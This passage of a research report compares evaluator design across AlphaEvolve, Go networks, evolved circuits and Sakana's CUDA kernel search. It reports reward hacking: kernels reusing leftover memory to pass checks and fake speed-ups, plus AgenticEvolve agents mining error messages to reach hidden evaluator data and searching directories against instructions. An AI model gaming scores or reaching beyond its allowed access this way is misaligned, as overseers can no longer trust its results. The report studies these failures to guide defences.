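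FunSearch needed evaluations that took at most about twenty minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve's evaluations can run for hours on many machines. AlphaEvolve also needs thousands of samples instead of millions, because it uses much stronger language models. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, published in 1969, needs 49.

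Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as how simple a program is. People can read the rest of the evaluator, but not how the model arrives at its grade. The grade still depends only on the program, so the evaluator remains artifact-scoped.

### The 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems mentioned earlier, beat it on several and fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. Beating the published bound for one simple inequality cost only a few dollars in calls to a cheap model.

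Some of the most interesting results came from asking for a program that works at every size. One problem was to find the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, over number systems that wrap around at a prime $p$. The evaluator ran each candidate program for many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets, which favoured general patterns over tricks for one prime. AlphaEvolve found slightly smaller sets than those known in three, four and five dimensions. In three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, then proved a formula for the size of one such set, and AlphaProof formalised the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the argument involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

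These successes depended heavily on the people involved. On a similar problem, over number systems of size $q = p^2$, the smallest known sets had about $q^2 - q^{3/2}$ points, and AlphaEvolve found only larger ones without hints. When the researchers told it only that the known size was possible, it soon came close to that size and eventually matched it. Experts in a subject always got better results than other users. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new idea.

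They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the evaluator. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator tests it at only a thousand points, the search may return a function that is negative between them. Evaluations that used cheap language models were also vulnerable. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises users to give programs that fail verification a score such as −10,000, but this only helps with failures that the verification catches. The reported cheats wasted computing time and, if nobody had noticed, would have put a false result into a mathematics paper, but none worked by influencing a person.

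### A scheduler scored on recorded workloads

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign each incoming job to a machine. Each job needs processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no further job fits. Better placement leaves fewer resources stranded, so the same machines can do more work.

Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the function that ranks machines for each job. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The function that AlphaEvolve found gives the machine a score of

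$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, among other considerations. The last two terms are smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the function favours machines on which the job uses up both resources in proportion. The first two favour machines with plenty of room.

For example, take a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory.

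| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Y | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| Z | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The job goes to Z. Machine Y comes last because the job would leave it with 2 processors and 56 GB, an unbalanced remainder that is likely to go unused.

During the search, a simulator scored each candidate function on historical snapshots of jobs and machines from across Google. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning function on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the function already in use, and Google deployed it across its entire fleet. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator and showed that the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that it had been in production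 for more than a year by May 2025. The 0.7% figure is Google's own, but Google had good reason to measure it carefully, since that share of its fleet is worth a great deal of money.

### Why the simulator counts as closed

Google's simulator takes jobs and machines from records and works out which jobs fit on which machines. When a job takes 8 GB of a machine's memory, the simulator subtracts 8 GB from what is available, which is bookkeeping of the same sort as counting the edges of a graph. The simulator in the earlier ranking example was world-scoped because it predicted how users would respond, but the published description of Google's simulator mentions no such prediction. Its score is therefore artifact-scoped on the ordinary reading, although the score from a simulator that also predicted behaviour would not be.

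A placement function might tend to leave no machine with room for a large job. Engineers whose large jobs kept waiting would learn to split them into small ones, which are easier to pack, and after a few months less capacity would be stranded. A live test of that length might well select this function because it changed the engineers' habits, which would then carry a control incentive. The function gains nothing from making engineers wait when it is tested on recorded workloads, because the large jobs in the record stay large and the simulator counts the capacity stranded when they don't fit.

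The deployed function acts on the world many times a day and may even change how engineers write their jobs, but no candidate did better in the search because of such a change. Google measured the function on the live fleet after choosing it, as a check. If Google had instead run dozens of functions on the fleet for months and kept the best, the search would have been world-scoped, even though it could have produced the same few lines of code.

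Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a calculation used in training its Gemini models, scoring each program by its running time on real chips. The inputs were fixed and the score did not depend on how people responded, but it did depend on the chip and whatever else was running on it, as well as on the program.

### From Google's machines to its customers

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) lists many later uses of the system. AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. For an electricity-grid planning problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It reduced unnecessary storage writes in one of Google's databases by 20%, and better routes saved the logistics company FM Logistic more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Google DeepMind,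 the system's vendor, chose these successes and listed no failures, but they show that people can turn many practical problems into a score on fixed inputs.

Anyone has been able to use AlphaEvolve through Google Cloud since July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that a customer provides a starting program and an evaluator. The evaluator is a script that runs on the customer's side and returns one or more numbers. Google asks for a deterministic script, and one that counted live clicks would not be deterministic, but AlphaEvolve receives only the numbers. The customer therefore decides whether AlphaEvolve runs a closed search or a world-scoped one.

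WPP, an advertising group, used AlphaEvolve to improve models that predict how well campaigns will do. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote WPP's lead data scientist as reporting accuracy gains of 5–10%, depending on the use. The score appears to have been accuracy on past campaigns. If so, it was artifact-scoped, because no candidate model could change how people had reacted to old advertisements. But an advertiser who then uses the model to search for the advertisement with the highest predicted response is running a world-scoped search, with an evaluator produced by an artifact-scoped search. Similarly, ranking code evolved on a fixed log of past bookings goes on to determine what people see.

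### A safe search can return an unsafe product

Tool-like safety is a property of the selection process. A closed score guarantees that the search is safe, but not that people can later use the product without coming to harm.

A safe search can return an unsafe product, most simply when a program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator reaches production. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran evolutionary searches on a benchmark in which a program must schedule 100 database transactions to finish as early as possible. The evaluator did not check that every transaction was scheduled, and the top program scheduled one and skipped the other 99. It scored about four times as high as any earlier result. This was harmless in a benchmark, but a bank that deployed the program would lose nearly all its transactions.

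A program can also do exactly what the score rewards and still behave badly on inputs that the search never tried, since nothing selects for or against its behaviour there. Google reduced that risk for the scheduler by testing the function on unseen workloads. Borg also limits the possible harm by using the function only to rank machines that it has already found able to run the job, so even a terrible ranking would waste capacity but not send a job to a machine that can't hold it. The function can't take other actions, such as sending an email or buying a server. It is also short enough to check by eye. A reader can see that the published version divides by zero if a job requests no memory, and can find out whether such jobs exist.

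Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, partly because engineers can read and debug the result. The artifact's legibility was therefore useful here. But a closed search could also have returned an unreadable network, with no more pressure to influence anyone, and engineers would have had much less reason to trust it in production.

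Misuse is harder to deal with because the product may work perfectly. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The teams' systems searched fixed copies of widely used open-source software for security flaws and wrote patches without human help. Broadly, a system earned points for demonstrating a flaw and for supplying a patch that removed it without breaking the program. Software can check both by running the code, so the score need not depend on how anyone responds.

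A search of this kind creates no more incentive to manipulate people than a search for cap sets does. But its results show how real software fails, which is useful both to the people who maintain that software and to anyone who wants to attack it. A flaw earns the same score whoever learns of it. Whether the findings help or harm depends on who receives them and whether users get the patch before an attacker learns of the flaw. Changing the evaluator's scope would not settle these questions of disclosure and access.

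### The request for paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay in story form, goes further and argues that an answer can itself become the danger. The system in the story is a language model that only predicts text, with no wishes, no memory between queries and no plans longer than about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model's answer is to buy them online, and the owner asks for a better way.

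This time the model returns a short script that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run all of that code. The owner reads the script and decides not to run it. The essay then describes what could have happened otherwise. The script might crash, or order a great many paperclips. Or one of the generated programs might detect that the others are badly coordinated and start improving them, until together they form a capable agent that no one designed.

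The essay argues that none of this requires a model that wants anything. A script that keeps trying ideas until one works is a good answer to the question, so a model that is good enough at answering will find it. According to the title, the danger lies in the quality of the answers, and agents are one way it does damage. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, since it can recommend calling another model.

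This is a valid criticism of judging a system by its search alone. A script that does nothing while a computer scores it may do a great deal once somebody runs it, even if its author has no motive. The scheduler is a mild real example, because it was also harmless text until Google used it to place jobs.

The story depends, however, on what the owner asks for. "Lots of paperclips by tomorrow" describes a state of the world, and an answer is good to the extent that acting on it would bring that state about. The essay states that the model estimates whether its script could work. In this report's terms, that estimate is a predicted response of the surroundings, so the implied evaluator is world-scoped. A script that recruits other programs is attractive because it can affect more of the world.

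Suppose the owner asks for a large cap set in eight dimensions and a checker counts the points. The best possible answer is a list of points, however capable the model is. More influence over the world would not make the list any larger once it is written down. So the essay doesn't show that strong optimisation is dangerous for every question, although its title can be read that way.

AlphaEvolve has produced shorter routes, smaller circuits and more fully used machines. People obtained these real-world results by scoring candidates on recorded or simulated inputs and then deciding for themselves whether to deploy the winner. The results weaken the fair objection that people mostly want things to happen in the world and that closed questions are a poor substitute. The objection is still partly right, because recorded inputs are of little help when what matters is how people will react to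 something new.

The essay also imagines a model that only helps to improve ordinary computers, which makes it easier for somebody else to build a dangerous AI. AlphaEvolve did something closely similar. The faster calculation described above shortened Gemini's training time by 1%, and Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits. Candidates were not scored on what faster training might later make possible, so the search did not select for faster AI development, but it still sped it up slightly. If faster AI development is dangerous, this was a harm from a closed search.

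The owner in the story reads the script and doesn't run it, but AlphaEvolve has to run programs to score them, and it runs thousands that no person has read. Google Cloud therefore recommends first checking whether the code should run at all, which includes a security review.

The cap-set search is also not entirely closed if the candidates are themselves search programs with a time limit. Extra computers can't raise the score of a finished list, but a program with 100 seconds to find a list could try more sets, and would probably score higher, if it took over other machines. Access to those machines would then carry a control incentive, even though the final count depends only on the points. Keeping the score closed therefore depends partly on limiting what a candidate can reach while it runs.

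## Go networks: an evaluator nobody can read

Programs that play Go use a neural network as their evaluator. The network, unlike Lean's kernel and the cap-set scorer, applies a rule that nobody can read, but it is still artifact-scoped because everything it scores lies on the board.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. No computer can play out every continuation, so a program has to stop before the end of the game and estimate who is winning.

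### Tree search with a value network

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board, makes this estimate with a value network. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the network takes a position and returns a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A second network, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability, based on how experts play. In this search loop, the policy network is the proposer, the value network is the evaluator, and the move is the artifact.

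The search consists of many simulations, each of which starts from the current position $s$ and repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, $P$ is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, and $N$ is the number of earlier visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and includes the result in the average of every move on the path. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

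Suppose there are two moves, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3, and $u$ is exactly $P/(1+N)$.

| Simulation | $Q+u$ for A | $Q+u$ for B | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | A | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | B | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.65 | B | … |

The policy network favours A, but after two evaluations the search turns to B. The value network's output therefore largely determines which move the program plays.

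AlphaGo also played each new position out to the end with quick, rough moves and averaged the result with the network's estimate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which uses only the network's estimate. AlphaZero plays against itself, the rules determine the result of each game, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the results.

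Nobody writes the rule that the network applies. It is spread over millions of numbers, none of which stands for anything a player would recognise, such as "this group is safe". Even the small network trained for a 9 × 9 board in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has about 7 million of these numbers.

By contrast, Stockfish 8, the chess program that AlphaZero played in 2017, had a readable evaluator. It scored a position as a weighted sum of features that people had defined, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. A strong player could read the list and object to a weight. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

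Stockfish has since moved to neural networks as well. The Stockfish project says it trained version 18 on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by another chess program, Lc0. People can no longer read Stockfish's evaluator, but it still scores only the board, so the change gave the program no new way to raise its score by influencing its users.

### Programs that beat KataGo

KataGo is a strong open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. An adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network, whose weights it could not access. As it improved, it faced stronger opponents, first later versions of KataGo and then versions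 that searched more per move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

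They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a much deeper fault. It plays so that KataGo builds a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
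|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. At 10 million simulations, a move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of its games. More search helps, but it can't reliably correct an evaluator that is confidently wrong about the positions the search reaches.

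The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose.

### Defences

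In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its training games. Within months the original adversary almost never won, but after further training it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence on later networks, and also tested two other defences.

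One of the two was a nine-round arms race in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other tested a possible cause. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it learned a local test for safe groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

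| Defended program | Search per move | Wins for a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, different attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attacks use rings. The exception gets KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This is a strange mistake, because one of the network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

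The defences did make attacks harder. The separate adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations. Each defence also worked well against the adversaries it was built for. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that none of their defences withstands a newly trained adversary.

Ju and colleagues got a more hopeful result by mixing transformer layers into a convolutional network. They played it against the original ring adversary from 24 prepared positions, and the adversary won 24% of the games, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. But the adversary had no chance to adapt to the new network, and adversaries that could adapt defeated the other defences. These experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so current versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

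### What opacity costs, and where the damage stops

KataGo appeared in 2019, and professionals used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring fault before they did. With a readable evaluator, someone could have checked how it decides whether a ring is safe, but KataGo had no rule to inspect. Being able to read the evaluator would not have guaranteed that anyone would find the fault, since faults also survived in Lean's public kernel.

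Opacity also made the ring fault hard to repair. One hand-written rule outside the network fixed the passing fault, but no one could write a similar fix for rings because no one knew which part of the network to change. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in one layer that behave differently when a single stone breaks the ring, which narrows down where to look but doesn't reveal the rule. The developers could only train the network on examples, and it learned those without learning the general idea, which an amateur picks up quickly.

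The damage, however, was limited to lost games. An error in the value network changes which positions the search favours, and therefore which moves KataGo plays. An opponent's mood or a spectator's opinion still does not count towards the score, so even with a badly wrong evaluator, KataGo gained nothing by influencing anyone outside the game.

The stakes were also low because the output was a move in a game. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could be disastrous.

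### Knowing the scope without reading the rule

The main objection to treating scope as more important than legibility is that one must be able to read an evaluator to know its scope. If so, nobody could show that a Go network scores only the board without knowing what it computes, and legibility would come first.

A function cannot depend on anything it doesn't receive, and Silver and colleagues list every input to AlphaZero's network. In Go, the network receives 17 grids of 19 × 19 numbers. Sixteen mark each player's stones in the last eight positions, and one gives the colour of the player to move. None of these 6,137 numbers describes who the opponent is or who is watching. A programmer can confirm this from the code that prepares the inputs, without examining the network itself. The objection is partly right, because someone still has to read that code, but doing so is far easier than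 reading the rule the network applies.

Checking a network's inputs is not enough to show that it is artifact-scoped. Suppose a network is trained to predict how many readers will click on a headline, and it receives only the headline. It passes the same test as AlphaZero's network, but it is world-scoped because its score is a predicted response. Checking the inputs rules out only measured responses. To rule out predicted ones, one also has to know what the network was trained to predict.

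The KataGo experiments show this difference. The adversary used KataGo's network design and inputs, so checking the inputs could not distinguish the two programs. KataGo's value network learned from games KataGo played against itself, while the adversary's learned from games against KataGo and so predicted how well a move would work against KataGo in particular. The adversary's search then found moves that are bad Go but cause KataGo to blunder. If the training opponent were a person, the same method would look for that person's weaknesses, though only through legal moves.

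Every Go position has a definite result under perfect play by both sides, just as a theorem is either provable or not. KataGo's evaluator learns to approximate that result through self-play. A move's value depends on the reply, but the evaluator does not predict how any real opponent would reply.

Games between people are a less clear case. Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's value network on such games, but it memorised results instead of learning to judge new positions. They switched to 30 million positions from self-play only to fix this. If training on human games had worked, the network might have learned to favour positions where people tend to make mistakes, so the switch probably also narrowed the network's scope.

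| Evaluator | What it receives | What it was trained to predict | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network | Board | Result of self-play | Artifact |
| Value network from human games | Board | Result between people | Partly world, predicted |
| Adversary's value network | Board | Result against KataGo | World, predicted |
| Click predictor | Headline | Readers' clicks | World, predicted |

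Both facts are usually in the developers' records, and finding them doesn't require reading the network. Outsiders may not have those records. For example, Tseng and colleagues can say only that two closed-source Go programs with the ring fault probably share KataGo's design. One network's scope can also depend on another network. Stockfish's networks learn from Lc0's evaluations, so their scope depends on what Lc0's network learned to predict.

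A language model that grades programs for simplicity, as AlphaEvolve allows, is harder to classify. It receives only the program, but its training probably included people's ratings of its answers, so its grade may partly predict what people would approve of. The training of such a model is too mixed to show whether it is artifact-scoped or world-scoped, so being able to read the network would help.

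## Scores on fixed tasks that the surroundings could change

A Go network's inputs and training records show what its designers wanted it to score, but not whether anything else affects the score. Evaluators and candidates run on real equipment, and in several searches, candidates scored well because of something in the room or on the machine that nobody had intended to count.

### An oscillator that was a radio

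Paul Layzell wanted a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally time such an oscillator with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so he searched for a design without one. His test board held ten transistors connected through electronic switches, and an evolutionary search run on a computer chose the switch settings.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the scoring rule. The computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds and took 20 readings of the output over about 2 milliseconds. If the signal's frequency was above 60 Hz, the score was

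$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big).$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the signal and $f$ is its average frequency. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings, so it rewards a steady signal. The bracket is largest when the frequency is on target, and $k$ converts frequency into volts so that 25 kHz counts as 3 volts. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just $a$. Layzell set that limit to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, so he had anticipated one signal from the surroundings. He rewarded strength because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and the search needed something to select for at the start.

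Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well even though their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying nearby PCs' radio signals, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

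Layzell wanted to measure the frequency that a circuit generated, but the evaluator measured the voltage at its output, and the formula doesn't depend on where the signal came from. With $a$ in volts, a circuit that generates a steady 25 kHz signal of 0.1 volts scores 3.1. One that relays a steady 20 kHz signal of 0.03 volts from the air scores 2.43, and a silent one scores 0.

Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because they used it as a connection to ground. Others stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

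Signals from the PCs affected Layzell's score, so it was not artifact-scoped. But the score created no incentive to control the PCs, because the circuits could not affect those signals, just as the lecturer in the earlier example could not affect student illness. It could have created one if a circuit had been able to switch on another PC.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

Candidate programs can often change the machine they run on. In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which searches for faster code for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. A kernel here is a small program that runs on a GPU, unrelated to Lean's kernel.

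The search starts from an operation written in PyTorch, a software library. Language models translate it into a kernel and then write variations, four at a time. The evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's, rejects the kernel if the outputs differ too much, and otherwise times it. In principle, the score depends only on the kernel, the test inputs and the chip.

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that their kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's own code on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. For some operations they reported speed-ups of 50 times or more. Each kernel cost about $15 in language-model use. Halfacree (2025) wrote in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company claimed gains of 10 to 100 times for common operations.

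A Twitter user who tested the kernels then helped Sakana discover that the search had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory. Some kernels had avoided the correctness check. Sakana wrote in its report that this happened "in a small percentage of cases", but in its public statement, quoted by Halfacree, it wrote "in a number of cases". Sakana also admitted in the statement to other exploits in the benchmark's tasks and apologised to readers.

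The smaller estimate looks too low. On the benchmark's simplest tasks, Sakana reported 63 successes and a median speed-up of 1.13 times. *EvoEngineer* (2025) reports that a re-run of the released kernels gave 22 successes and a median of 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than PyTorch. Differences in equipment might explain part of the drop. The paper also reports that repeating Sakana's search with the flaw fixed gave 49 successes and a median of 1.10, so the method does work, but it typically gains about 10% on these tasks.

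Sakana published a revised system and a stricter benchmark that September. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, report that the revised system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the old tasks, but only 1.49 times once they excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The new benchmark varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways. Language models also screen each kernel before it runs, which saves computing time, but they judged correctness accurately in only 73–82% of cases, depending on the type of error, which is far too low for them to be the only check.

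### A fault in the rule or a path through the machine

Halfacree mentions that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because kernels reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. A toy evaluator shows how this can happen:

```
buffer = [0, 0, 0]

def reference(x):
    for i in range(3):
        buffer[i] = 2 * x[i]
    return list(buffer)

def candidate(x):
    return list(buffer)

def score(x):
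    expected = reference(x)
    start = perf_counter()
    answer = candidate(x)
    seconds = perf_counter() - start
    return seconds if answer == expected else None
```

The task is to double three numbers as fast as possible. The evaluator runs the reference program first, which leaves 2, 4, 6 in the buffer for the input 1, 2, 3. The candidate does no arithmetic and returns whatever the buffer contains, so it passes in almost no time. If the evaluator ran the candidate first, the candidate would return three zeros and fail.

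The rule in this example, "correct answers, as fast as possible", is fine. The candidate gets its score through memory it shares with the evaluator. Separating the two, for example by running each in its own process, fixes the problem.

In other cases the rule itself is faulty. Lange and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found problems in about 40 of the original benchmark's tasks. In some, the correct outputs were very small numbers. Suppose every correct value is below 0.000001 and the evaluator tolerates errors of up to 0.00001. A kernel that returns only zeros then passes, however well isolated the machine is. Fixing this requires changing the task or the tolerance.

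Rerunning the winner on a clean machine, first with the old tests and then with new ones, can help distinguish these cases.

| Why the candidate scored well | Old tests, clean machine | New tests, clean machine |
|---|---|---|
| It does the task well | High | High |
| The rule accepts wrong answers | High | High, if the new tests share the fault |
| It reused an answer left in memory | Low | Low |
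| It contains answers copied from hidden tests | High | Low |

The first two rows can look identical, so someone also has to read the rule. But reading the rule would not have exposed the shared buffer, because that fault is in how the evaluator runs the programs.

A program that contains copied answers is a more awkward case. It scores well on the old tests wherever it runs, so its score still depends only on the program and fixed data. But if the answers are stored on a protected computer, breaking into that computer is a way to raise the score. This creates a control incentive on the computer's protection, even though the protection isn't part of the scoring rule.

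### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

Developers call all these exploits reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for when models in training settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists three risks for people who write evaluators for AlphaEvolve.

When a score is a weighted sum of several goals, the search may improve whichever part is easiest and ignore the rest. Google Cloud therefore advises lowering that part's weight after two or three trial runs.

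The search may also break a constraint when the gain in score exceeds the penalty. Suppose the best design within the limits scores 100, and a design that exceeds them by 2 units scores 130 before any penalty. With a penalty of 10 per unit, the illegal design still wins with 130 − 20 = 110, but at 20 per unit it drops to 90 and loses. Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, telling the language model that such solutions are invalid regardless of their score.

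These two risks come from the rule and would exist even on a perfectly sealed machine. The remaining risk that Google Cloud lists is that a candidate exploits the evaluation function, either through faults in the rule, such as rounding errors at extreme values, or through leaked test data. The remedies are fixed random seeds and a final test of the winners on data the search has not used.

The general precautions mostly protect the place where the code runs:

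- Reject candidates that use certain Python features, including the modules `os` and `sys`.
- Confirm that the candidate has not changed code outside the part it may edit.
- Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Be suspicious of a program that finishes within microseconds.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see.

This advice is sensible, but following it doesn't seal the environment. The list of forbidden features omits `open`, Python's ordinary function for reading files. Running a program twice would not catch the toy candidate above, because it gets the same answer from the buffer both times. The time limit might catch it, but small GPU kernels can legitimately finish in microseconds.

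The advice to hide the scoring code also complicates the case for legibility, because a proposer that can read the code may find its faults before people do. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents that could see a project's whole codebase sometimes reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. These came from kernels that could store their first outputs and return them again while still passing the correctness checks.

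### Agents that run their own experiments

The language models in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve normally cannot try anything out between one scored candidate and the next. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system of three agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. The agents work in parallel and can copy from one another's programs, and each can run up to ten experiments before it submits a program for scoring.

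Peng and colleagues compared this system with the same system with its experiments disabled. One task was to pack items of different sizes, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. Another was to schedule jobs in a workshop to finish with little delay. The agents knew how the test cases were generated but could not see them. The table gives averages over five runs, and lower is better. Excess bins are relative to a theoretical minimum, and lateness is relative to a published scheduling rule.

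| Language model | Excess bins, with experiments | Excess bins, without | Lateness, with experiments | Lateness, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% | 5.54% | 0.840 | 0.970 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% | 6.30% | 0.847 | 0.928 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% | 5.98% | 0.820 | 0.981 |

Experiments helped in every case, though the difference in lateness for GLM was not statistically significant. The gains persisted on new test cases, so they did not come from fitting the hidden ones. In one run, the agent simulated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps too small for any item. It then designed a rule that avoids such gaps, and its first submission cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

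The experiments made each run several times as expensive, at up to about $4.50. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the cheaper version would catch up if given the same budget for more submissions.

The agents with experiments recovered the right structure in eleven of twelve equation-fitting problems, while those without experiments recovered it in six. The agents with experiments needed 316 scored submissions, compared with 3,988 for the others. Each version ran only once per problem, so luck may account for some of the difference. Even so, developers have good reason to give proposers tools.

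The agents' programs and experiments ran as ordinary processes on the host computer, with no operating-system sandbox to restrict them. Peng and colleagues therefore audited the records for attempts to reach hidden data. They found one successful attempt, in an early run of the version *without* experiments. An error message had revealed where the evaluator was stored. Later programs from the same agent used that location to find the training data, analysed the data during scoring and returned the results in further error messages. The answer then spread to the other two agents.

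The programs had found only data that the version with experiments is given, so they had got around a handicap in the comparison but had not faked a score. But the test data and the true equations were on the same computer, and a similar search might have found those too. Peng and colleagues discarded the runs, shortened the error messages and blocked submitted programs from accessing files.

Attempts to get information from the evaluator continued in the final runs of the equation tests, but none succeeded. In the version without experiments, the agent tried to extract values from the evaluation in fourteen submissions across six runs. In the version with experiments, one script searched the host's directories for the evaluator's source code, although the agent was instructed to stay in its own directory.

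The successful access came from the version with fewer tools, which suggests that tools are not the whole problem. A submitted program runs code during scoring, whether or not the agent has a separate tool for experiments. A persistent agent can also remember a clue, such as a file location in an error message, and follow it up in later submissions.

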